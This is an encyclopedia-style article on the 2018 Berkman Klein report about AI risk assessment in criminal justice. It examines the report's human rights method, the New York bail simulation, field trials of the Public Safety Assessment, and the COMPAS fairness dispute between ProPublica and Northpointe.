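# Filippo Raso and the Berkman Klein report on AI risk assessment in criminal justice

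## The report, its authors and its method

Courts and parole boards in many countries use risk assessment tools, which are questionnaires or programs that use facts about a person to score the chance of a later arrest, conviction or missed court date. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether to keep an accused person in jail until trial. In *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*, Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018) examined how scores produced by software affect the rights of accused and convicted people.

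Filippo Raso, Hannah Hilligoss, Vivek Krishnamurthy, Christopher Bavitz and Levin Kim published their report on 25 September 2018 as Research Publication 2018-6 of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard University. Criminal justice is the first of the six fields they cover; the others are credit scoring, medical diagnosis, online content moderation, hiring and essay grading. Bavitz, a Harvard law professor and the senior author, led the project that produced the report. According to the centre's *Algorithms and Justice* page, the project's staff also set out to build a database of the risk assessment tools in use. Readers have downloaded the report more than 20,000 times from the Social Science Research Network, an online archive.

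The Government of Canada sponsored the work. Harvard Law School described the money in its announcement of the report as partial funding from the Digital Inclusion Lab at Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry. The lab had drafted a strategy paper on AI and human rights, which the authors list as one of two significant documents from the young debate. They state that the views in the report are theirs alone.

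### Filippo Raso

Raso graduated from Harvard Law School in 2018 and was about to join a Washington law firm when the report appeared. In Harvard Law School's announcement, he said that private companies write most of the code that now influences everyday life, and that "the fairness of these tools must be ensured". He treated as central the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out companies' human rights responsibilities regardless of what national law requires, and predicted that they would "only grow in relevance". The only specific field he discussed was credit, not criminal justice, and he was pleasantly surprised that AI might open lending to people whom older credit scores excluded.

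Raso has continued to work on AI. In an October 2018 blog post, *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"*, Krishnamurthy, Hilligoss and Raso argued that human rights deserve "pride of place" among the guides to AI development. An undated profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Filippo Raso, CIPP/US*, describes him as a senior associate at the law firm Hogan Lovells who advises clients on AI governance and algorithmic bias, and lists a talk on AI at the association's 2023 summit. With W. James Denvil and Dan Whitehead, he wrote Hogan Lovells' *NIST publishes Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework and resources*, about a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The article advises companies on their internal controls and does not discuss courts or prisons. The 2018 report's conclusions about risk scores therefore belong to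 its five authors jointly.

### Human rights as the yardstick

Raso and colleagues take a legal view of human rights. They identify each right by its article in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. The declaration did not bind states, but two later treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, set out the same rights in more detail and bind the states that ratified them. Under the Guiding Principles of 2011, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm to rights, keep checking for such harm, and provide a remedy when it happens. Like the declaration, these principles are not legally binding, but they matter here because private firms develop so much of the software.

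Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, relayed one critic's argument that the Universal Declaration cannot stand in for ethics, because an act can be wrong without violating anyone's rights. Lying, for example, can be wrong even though people have no general right to be told the truth. This objection only partly applies to the report, since Raso and colleagues want to expand the debate on ethics to include human rights, not replace it. But their chapter on criminal justice contains a problem of the kind the critic had in mind. They doubt whether it is fair to treat a person more harshly merely for sharing characteristics with others who reoffended. They call such questions vexing, but don't tie this one to any article of the Declaration or answer it.

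### Where the scores enter, and three generations of tools

After an arrest, a judge must decide whether to release the accused, perhaps on bail, or order pretrial detention, which means jail until the trial. The judge wants to know whether the accused will come back to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime. At sentencing, the judge considers the risk of recidivism, or reoffending, and a high risk score may count in favour of a longer term. A parole board makes much the same forecast when it considers releasing a prisoner early. Kehl, Guo and Kessler (2017), in *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, called the use of risk assessment tools at sentencing a relatively recent development. The Partnership on AI noted with some alarm, in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, that several US jurisdictions had passed laws requiring the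 tools.

Raso and colleagues trace statistical risk assessment to the 1920s, when statisticians began to look for objective facts that predicted which parolees would reoffend. According to The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained*, risk assessment has been part of the US criminal justice system since at least the 1930s, but for decades it depended mainly on the judgment of a psychologist, social worker or probation officer.

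Raso and colleagues describe a first generation of statistical tools that people score by hand. Statisticians compare offenders who reoffended with those who did not, pick out the facts that separate the two groups, and build a questionnaire from them. These facts include some that are fixed or nearly so, such as age and gender, and others that can change, such as a person's skills or psychological profile. Their example is the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which statisticians designed but which staff with little or no statistical training fill in.

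Automated tools came next, with software doing the analysis, though most still need someone to type in the answers to a questionnaire. The newer ones take all their data from government databases; Raso and colleagues give the example of MnSTARR 2.0, which Minnesota was then developing. They argue that full automation makes predictions more accurate, because a program interprets all data in the same way and can take in more variables than a clerk could enter. Consistency removes disagreement between assessors, but it doesn't ensure accuracy, because a program that uses a misleading arrest record will repeat the same error every time.

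The latest generation of risk assessment tools uses machine learning, so the weight of each risk factor shifts as new data arrive. In theory, such tools should improve over time, and the report's main evidence is a simulation on New York City bail data. However, their results often cannot be reproduced or meaningfully explained.

The report uses "AI" for both programs that apply fixed rules and programs that learn, provided they automate a decision that once required human intelligence and are in use or close to it. A simple formula therefore counts as AI if it is automated, but as an earlier method if it is worked out on paper.

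### The two-step method

The method starts from the fact that criminal courts treated people unfairly long before they used software. An analyst who counts injustices only in a court that uses risk scores will blame the software for harm that judges, police and legislators were already doing. The analyst can also credit the software for good that they were already doing. Raso and colleagues think this confusion contributes to the extreme claims of both optimists and pessimists. In Harvard Law School's announcement, Krishnamurthy asked whether the blame for an AI system's racist sentences lies with the system or with the human judges who discriminated for hundreds of years.

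The first step is to establish the baseline, meaning the good and bad effects an institution already has on human rights. This includes how well existing remedies, such as appeals, work. The second step is to identify what changes once AI is introduced. If the institution's record on a right improves, AI has had a positive impact on that right, even if the record remains bad. In a hypothetical city, judges needlessly jail 300 people a year, and the number falls to 200 after they start to consult a risk score. By this method, AI has had a positive impact on the right to liberty, although judges still needlessly jail 200 people a year.

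The comparison needs a clear baseline, which is hard to choose in criminal justice. By 2018 courts had used both unaided judges and hand-scored questionnaires, and a program might well outperform a judge's intuition without outperforming the questionnaire. The authors describe both under the heading of the traditional approach and do not always make clear in their conclusions which one they mean.

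Raso and colleagues name at least three sources of AI's effects on rights. An assessor can examine two of them, the quality of the training data and the system's design, before a court adopts a tool. A program trained on biased records will reproduce the bias and may make it worse. In criminal justice, the worry is that police scrutinise minority communities more closely, so those communities are overrepresented in the records and the program gives too much weight to facts that are close proxies for race. Design affects rights because designers decide what the program should optimise and which facts it may consider.

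The remaining source, which the authors call complex interactions, is harder to deal with. A system operates in an environment that its makers did not build, and the results may surprise them. For example, judges might follow a high score for some defendants and disregard it for others, so that a tool that seemed even-handed before it was used has unequal effects in court. Some of these effects may go undetected even after the system is in operation.

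### The baseline in criminal justice

Step one, applied to the courts, starts with human decision-makers. Raso and colleagues write that societies developed procedural rights to protect defendants from everything from deliberate abuse of power to unconscious influences such as racism and fatigue. They cite Abel and Watters (2005) on how a defendant's attractiveness and smile affect attributions of guilt, and Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) on extraneous factors in judges' decisions. They think no existing system comes close to respecting defendants' rights perfectly.

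The authors find several faults in the hand-scored tools that were meant to help. The LSI-R and similar tools may ask for subjective judgments, such as whether someone is engaging in antisocial behaviour, so two assessors can answer differently about the same person. Researchers call the degree of agreement between assessors inter-rater reliability, and where it is low, a person's score depends partly on who filled in the form.

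A second fault, which is harder to fix, is in the data. Judges have historically given long prison terms to the people they thought most dangerous, and people in prison cannot reoffend in the community. Suppose that judges consider 100 offenders highly dangerous, imprison 80 and release 20. The records then show how the 20 behaved, but not what the other 80 would have done if released. The 20 are a poor guide to the 80, since the judges presumably had reasons for choosing whom to release. Better software cannot fix this, because every tool that learns from these records lacks the same information.

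Uneven policing may also distort minorities' scores, and a tool developed and tested on the majority may not predict well for other groups. The Supreme Court of Canada had made the second point a few months earlier in *Ewert v. Canada*.

The resulting baseline is mixed. Raso and colleagues call the older tools' effect on life, liberty and security unclear, because the tools may improve on judges with almost unlimited discretion but also wrongly classify some people as high-risk, and those people receive harsher sentences. The authors already see harm to the right to a fair trial, because courts lack the capacity to review how the tools work and the tools' apparent objectivity hides the subjective choices inside them. If hand-scored tools had already damaged this right, then in step two AI deserves a negative mark only for the damage it adds, which the authors attribute to the secrecy of private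 developers and the obscurity of machine learning.

### Limits and verdicts

Raso and his co-authors acknowledge that their study is desk research. They found little information on how individual systems work, partly because the technology was new and partly because companies treat such information as commercially sensitive. They therefore drew what they call reasonable inferences about likely effects, in the detail usual for an assessment of a whole sector. They consulted people from technology and human rights groups about the method, which gives it some support but does not establish that any particular verdict is right. They also acknowledge that their choice of which rights to examine was subjective. They mostly set privacy aside in the case studies because, they argue, nearly every AI system affects it and the debate needed to move on to other rights.

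A chart in the report sorts the effects into positive, indeterminate and negative. The table below follows the chart's captions and the authors' written summary, which support some verdicts better than others. The positive verdict is that low-risk defendants gain liberty if the tools predict better than humans do, but the authors cite Dressel and Farid (2018) as having questioned that condition. The summary contains no verdict for Articles 9 and 12, but the captions mention a harm and no benefit, so "negative" is the natural reading.

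Article 9 fits the method badly. In the caption, Raso and colleagues warn that an algorithm may wrongly classify someone as high-risk and so lead to arbitrary detention. Judges make that mistake too, and by the report's own rule AI does harm here only if it makes the mistake more common or harder to correct. Raso and colleagues don't compare algorithms with judges on either point. Articles 3 and 9 also concern largely the same decision, whether to detain someone, so the same program is rated positively for the people it helps to free and negatively for the people it misjudges. They would not find this odd, since they stress that the same system can serve a right for some people and harm it for others.

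Footnotes 74 and 76 of the report swap two articles. Footnote 74 cites Article 2 for life and liberty, and footnote 76 cites Article 3 for equality. The report's chart lists both correctly.

| Article of the Universal Declaration | Right | Verdict | Ground that the authors give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Life, liberty and personal security | Positive | Low-risk people may go free more often and serve shorter sentences; the public may see less crime |
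| 2 and 7 | Freedom from discrimination; equality before the law | Indeterminate | Tools may repeat bias in the training data, yet may still reduce racial disparities in bail and sentencing |
| 9 | Freedom from arbitrary arrest and detention | Negative | Algorithms may wrongly class some people as high-risk |
| 10 and 11 | Fair public hearing; presumption of innocence | Negative | Secrecy, complexity and inscrutable results make the tools hard to challenge in court |
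| 12 | Privacy | Negative | The tools depend on collecting, storing and analysing large amounts of personal data |

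## The New York City bail study and the right to liberty

Raso and colleagues base their positive conclusion about the right to liberty mainly on a simulation of bail decisions in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked what would have happened if the city's judges had jailed defendants strictly in order of predicted risk. They worked from records of past decisions, with no judges taking part and no court using the risk predictions.

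### How the simulation works

The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 whose cases reached a judge for a pretrial release decision. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the sample the researchers analysed. Of those released, 15.2% missed a required court date and 25.8% were rearrested before their cases ended.

The program used a defendant's age, current charge and past record, including earlier missed court dates, to estimate the probability that the defendant would miss court. It did this with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has a previous arrest, and gives each final group a probability. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Kleinberg and colleagues tested the program on cases kept out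 of the training data, and it still predicted well. Among released defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, 56.3% missed court. Judges had released almost half of the defendants at that level of risk.

It is harder to show that the program would make better decisions than judges, because the records lack outcomes for jailed defendants, a problem the older tools also had. A judge may also have had a good reason that is not in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo, which a judge can see but which is not in the program's data.

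They got around part of this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so strict and lenient judges faced similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If these slightly stricter judges had ranked people as the program did, all the extra people they jailed would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. The extra jailing reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing by predicted risk could have achieved the same reduction by raising the share of defendants jailed by 2.8 points instead of 6.6.

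This is the study's best evidence that judges misjudge risk, because the lenient judges had released similar people, whose behavior was recorded. But it only concerns which additional people to jail. To increase liberty, the court must release people whom judges had jailed, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They assumed at first that jailed defendants would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records.

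To see where the gain comes from, suppose that 100 defendants come before a court. Twenty are high-risk, each with a 50% chance of missing court, and 80 are low-risk, each with a 10% chance. The judges are not very good at telling the two groups apart, so they jail ten high-risk and 20 low-risk people. Of the 70 people they release, about five of the ten high-risk people and six of the 60 low-risk people miss court, for a total of about 11.

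Now suppose the court jails 14 of the high-risk people and nobody else. About 11 people still miss court, three of the six high-risk people who are free and eight of the 80 low-risk people. The court has jailed 14 people instead of 30, and no more people miss court than before. If it kept jailing 30 people but chose all 20 high-risk defendants and ten others, only about seven people would miss court.

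### The size of the gain

The result depends on how badly the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation with more pessimistic assumptions about those even the most lenient judges would have jailed.

| Assumed rate of missed court dates among those people | Fewer people jailed, with no more missed court dates | Fewer missed court dates, with as many people jailed |
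|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 41.9% | 24.7% |
| Twice the prediction | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| Three times the prediction | 29.4% | 18.4% |
| All of them would miss court | 18.5% | 14.4% |

The worst case is extreme, since it treats every jailing decision by the most lenient judges as correct. Even so, the paper's headline bounds for this case may overstate the program's advantage over the judges. By the underlying rates, which the paper also gives, the program still does better. In the worst case, 10.49% of all defendants miss court, against 11.34% under the judges' actual decisions, a fall of only 7.5%. The jailing rate falls from 26.4% to 23.43%, or by about 11%. In the other rows, the rates and percentages roughly agree.

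Raso and colleagues round the gains to 40% and 25%, figures that depend on the most favourable assumption. In their main results, Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" to mean failure to appear in court, because New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight when they set bail. The 25% is therefore a fall in missed court dates. Rearrests also fall, but by 11.1%, or by 17.7% if the program is retrained to predict them.

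The gains were smaller outside New York. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, this time counting both missed court dates and rearrests as misconduct. Jailing defendants by predicted risk could have reduced the number in jail by 24.5% without increasing misconduct, or reduced misconduct by 18.8% without jailing more people.

The New York result is more impressive because the program did better than judges who already received release recommendations from a simple, hand-scored six-item checklist. However, the checklist predicted poorly, and judges seem to have given it little weight.

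Rambachan's (2024) later analysis of the same records supports a narrower use of the program. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. Replacing judges' decisions where they make such mistakes improved the results. Whether replacing every decision improved them depended on how much one valued fewer people in jail against less misconduct.

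### Race and the jail population

Kleinberg and colleagues write in their abstract that these gains are possible while "significantly reducing the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail". The program did not produce this reduction by itself. Black and Hispanic people made up 82.0% of all defendants and 88.9% of those judges jailed. When the researchers jailed the same number of people by predicted risk, the Black and Hispanic share of those jailed rose slightly to 90.1%, although the program had no information about race.

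The Black and Hispanic share of the jail population fell only when the researchers changed the release rule. They ranked each racial group separately and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once each group's share of the jail population matched its share of all defendants. Missed court dates still fell by 23.0%, so the change gave up very little of the program's benefit. But a court would have to take race into account explicitly to get this result, not just install the program. If the court used the program to jail far fewer people, fewer Black and Hispanic people would probably be in jail, even if their share stayed the same.

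### Whether tools predict better than people

Dressel and Farid (2018), whom Raso and colleagues cite as a reason for doubt, found that people with no legal training predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results. When they varied the conditions, algorithms were more accurate than people on all three other datasets they tried, and the gap was especially wide when participants weren't told immediately after each answer whether it was right. Algorithms also did better when the information included more risk factors.

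Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think immediate feedback probably explains why Dressel and Farid's participants did so well. Judges don't get such feedback after each bail decision. Participants in these experiments also read a short list of relevant facts, while a judge has to deal with police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court.

Some of that extra information could help a judge, and Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether it did. They trained another program to predict judges' decisions, without data on how defendants behaved after release. Jailing people according to these predictions led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' real decisions did. Judges apparently did worse when they departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of their mood or a defendant's appearance. This is a good reason to think a consistent tool could help.

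The reply to Dressel and Farid is therefore fairly strong on statistical prediction in general, but it does not show that the particular tool a court buys will outperform that court's judges.

### When a judge only sees the score

In their New York simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed as a base case that judges would follow every recommendation. They wrote that only pilot programmes could show the actual effect. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's 2017 digest of the study for officials, warned that even a perfect model would not improve outcomes if practitioners were unwilling to use it.

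Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a non-commercial tool that scores defendants using their age and eight facts about their criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a bail recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly selected the hearings at which the court official setting bail would see the PSA. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), they wrote that this was, to their knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

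Randomisation also helps with the missing outcomes. Since chance decides who sees the score, both groups of hearings should include about the same share of defendants who would commit a crime if released without cash bail. If fewer of these defendants are released without cash bail in one group, more must have received cash bail there. Researchers can therefore work out which group has more mistakes, but they cannot count all the mistakes in either.

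Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when they did not see it and about 76% when they did. Error rates did not differ significantly. With or without the PSA, judges required no cash from about three-quarters of defendants. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges, because it recommended cash bail more often than they imposed it, including for more people who would not have committed a crime if released.

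Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found no significant change in days spent in jail before trial, missed court dates, new crime or racial fairness. They suspect that the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County and that cash bail did little to prevent misconduct. The trial shows that a court can adopt a well-known tool, and its judges can follow it somewhat more often than chance would produce, without significantly reducing the time people spend in jail before trial. It does not refute the New York simulation, because the PSA is a much simpler tool than the program that Kleinberg and colleagues built.

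A larger trial in four Utah counties is more encouraging. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges made the first bail decision from paper files alone. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who saw the recommendation released 23.6% of defendants on those terms, compared with 18.3% for judges who did not. With about 5,000 cases in each group, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is evidence that a score can make judges more lenient, but it doesn't measure time in jail, because some defendants stayed there for other reasons and others could pay bail.

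Wisconsin and Utah differed partly because their judges started from different baselines. Dane County's judges were already more lenient than the PSA's recommendations, which therefore gave them little reason to release more people. Utah's judges were much harsher than the recommendations, but most of the gap between the recommendations and their decisions still remained.

Such effects may also fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect did not last beyond two months.

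The evidence on sentencing is similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) of Virginia, where a tool introduced in 2003 recommended some offenders for alternatives to prison. In a simulation, if judges had followed every recommendation, imprisonment and sentence lengths would have fallen and reoffending would have risen slightly. But judges often overrode the tool, and its influence declined over time. Their departures from its advice tended to be lenient for some defendants, depending on age, marital status and employment, but were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

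Judges are sometimes right to override a score. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025), which the review also covers, some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct especially well. A rule that forced every judge to follow the score would remove the useful overrides along with the harmful ones.

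Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI has so far had "at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions". They cite an earlier analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They also mention a machine-learning tool used by Pennsylvania's parole board, but their conclusion does not cover parole. Evidence from bail and sentencing cannot settle how AI affects parole decisions, because parole boards have different information and deal with people who have already served time.

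Kentucky got a much larger effect by taking the decision away from judges. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, with no bail to pay. Total hours in detention fell by 43%, about as much as in the New York simulation, but missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests did not change significantly.

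### One tool, two verdicts

In the invented court, the same tool can earn a positive mark under Article 3, on liberty, and a negative one under Article 9, on arbitrary detention. When the court starts to jail people by predicted risk, the 20 low-risk people whom the judges had jailed go free. But the court now jails 14 high-risk people instead of ten, and on average two of the additional four would have come back to court. Those two lose their liberty because of a wrong prediction, and they cannot prove it wrong because they never get the chance to come back.

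In New York, 56.3% of the released defendants in the riskiest 1% missed court, so nearly 44% did not. A rule that jailed everyone in that group would detain many people who would have returned to court despite their very high risk scores.

But the two-step method requires a comparison with the judges' mistakes. In the invented court, judges jailed 23 people who would have come back, compared with seven under the new rule. If a tool works this well, Article 9 should get a positive mark too.

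The negative mark suits a tool that makes more of these mistakes than judges do, or that leads judges to make more of them. There is some evidence of this in Dane County, where the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than judges did. Among people who scored five out of six for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58% when officials did not see it. Griffin and colleagues found no overall reduction in crime to justify this, although time in jail did not rise overall either. In Utah, the PSA moved judges the other way. The verdicts on both articles therefore depend on the tool, the local formula that turns its scores into advice, and how strict the judges were before.

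Even an accurate score estimates only what a person will do if released. As Imai and colleagues point out, it does not show whether cash bail would change that, which matters when judging whether detention is arbitrary. Some people, for example, would commit a crime with or without cash bail, and others would do so only if the court imposed it. In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues estimated that cash bail would prevent misconduct by only about 5% of the people arrested.

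## COMPAS in Broward County and the right to equality

Raso and colleagues could not decide whether risk scores help or harm the right to equality, because their two main pieces of evidence conflict. In the New York simulation, the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population fell, but only under a release rule that took race into account. The other evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool from Northpointe (now Equivant). Raso and colleagues describe it as the most widely used algorithmic tool of its kind in the United States. In May 2016 the US investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

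### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed at that stage. They then searched court, jail and prison records up to April 2016 for new arrests, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They matched records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75% of them.

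COMPAS converts answers to a questionnaire into a recidivism score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" group and checked who was arrested again within two years. Its error tables cover 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| Outcome within two years | COMPAS score | Black defendants | White defendants |
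|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | Low (1–4) | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest | Higher (5–10) | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest | Low (1–4) | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest | Higher (5–10) | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica's main finding comes from the first two rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.8% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had a higher-risk score. These are the false positive rates. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest who had a low score, was 28.0% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7% for white defendants (461 of 966). COMPAS's errors therefore tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white ones.

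Raso and colleagues report the 45% and 23% correctly but misdescribe other parts of the study. They write that COMPAS had nearly the same "accuracy rate" for both groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Those figures are positive predictive values, the share of people with a higher-risk score who did reoffend (1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants and 505 of 854 white defendants). Accuracy also counts the people whom COMPAS correctly scored as low risk. Calculated from the same table, it is about 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants, so it is lower for the group with the higher predictive value. This is an easy mistake to make from ProPublica's own summary, which describes the 63% and 59% as how often the algorithm "correctly predicted recidivism".

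Raso and colleagues also call these people convicts, but they were defendants awaiting trial. The two groups in the 45% and 23% comparison share only the absence of a new arrest and may differ in age, criminal record and current charge, so the report is wrong to call the white defendants "similarly-situated".

### Northpointe and the critics

Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique, which mainly argued that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both races. Among defendants with such a score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not arrested again, so if anything the score was wrong slightly more often about white defendants. This is the error rate a judge can use, because a judge at a bail hearing knows the score but not the outcome. A defendant who would not be arrested again has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance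 that such a defendant gets a higher-risk score.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), sided with Northpointe on the statistics but said they did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants using the standards for bias in educational and psychological tests, under which the same score should predict the same result in each group. COMPAS scores nearly did. Among people with a low score, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 56% and 53% for medium scores and 75% and 73% for high scores. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each race. When one defendant with a new arrest was compared with one of the same race without, the one with the new arrest had the higher score about 70% of the time among Black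 defendants and 69% among white defendants.

Some of their other criticisms are less convincing. They objected that Northpointe designed the recidivism score for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica replied that Broward County used the score primarily for pretrial decisions. Northpointe may therefore not be to blame, but the scores still affected the defendants. Flores and colleagues also objected to merging medium and high scores. With ProPublica's grouping, they found false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. Counting only high scores lowered the rates to 14% and 5% but increased the ratio between them. The critics thus reproduced the disparity and disagreed with ProPublica mainly about whether to call it bias.

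ProPublica also made a mistake in this exchange. Its likelihood ratios showed that a higher-risk score multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But its own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. Although a higher score raised the odds more for white defendants, their odds were lower to begin with.

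ProPublica's sample had an error that went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people assessed after 1 April 2014 who had no new arrest, because it could not follow them for two years. But it had kept 998 people assessed after that date who did have a new arrest. This inflated the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Correcting the error lowers the rate from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants.

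| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

The false positive rates cannot change, because the 998 extra people all had a new arrest and these rates are calculated only from people who had none. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 had much the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's defence is a little weaker, since the gap in predictive value grows from four points to six, and a white defendant with a higher-risk score was slightly more likely than not to have no new arrest.

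### Whether race itself affects the score

After adjusting for age, sex, past crimes, the current charge and later reoffending, ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. This is a stronger accusation than one of unequal error rates, because it suggests COMPAS scores people differently by race even when their records are alike.

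Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, think this result comes from a faulty assumption about age. ProPublica sorted people into three age bands, under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Northpointe keeps its formula secret, but Rudin and colleagues plotted raw scores against age and inferred that scores fall steeply through the twenties and more slowly later on. A 19-year-old and a 24-year-old would get quite different scores because of age alone, yet ProPublica's model treats them as the same age. Since race and age are correlated in the Broward data, an effect of age can show up in the model as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

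They could not confirm it, because they lacked the questionnaire answers about drug use, work and education. They also found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score, so questions closely tied to poverty, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, may influence it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, entered age in years rather than in bands. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, past crimes and charge, down from about 2.6 times without the adjustment. But a linear adjustment also fails to capture the nonlinear relationship between age and the score. It is still unclear how much race or its proxies matter in COMPAS.

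Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only a defendant's age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. A court that used the simple rule "younger people are riskier" could therefore wrongly flag Black defendants more often than white defendants without ever considering race.

### Why no tool could satisfy both sides

ProPublica wanted equal error rates and Northpointe pointed to equal predictive values. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a tool with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Her proof is an identity, which holds for any table of this kind:

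False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. The counts for Black defendants show why the equation holds. The first term is the number of people with a new arrest divided by the number without one, 1,901/1,795. The second is the number of wrong higher-risk scores divided by the number of right ones, 805/1,369. The third is the share of people with a new arrest who had a higher-risk score, 1,369/1,901. Multiplying the three terms cancels 1,901 and 1,369 and leaves 805/1,795, the false positive rate.

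Suppose Northpointe had given COMPAS the same predictive value (61.4%) and false negative rate (37.4%) for both races, matching the figures for all 7,214 people. Then only the base rates would differ, at 51.4% for Black and 39.4% for white defendants, and the formula would give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The gap would shrink only from 21 points to 16. The same calculation with Barenstein's corrected counts gives similar rates of 43% and 25%.

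Chouldechova set out the possible trade-offs. A designer could keep predictive values equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, but their false negative rate would have to rise from 28% to around 70%. COMPAS would then give a low score to most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Or a court could use a different cut-off for each race and let the predictive values differ. Chouldechova thought this might be preferable in some cases, and even a small difference in predictive value gives the designer much more freedom. But two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which is hard to reconcile with equality before the law as most people understand it.

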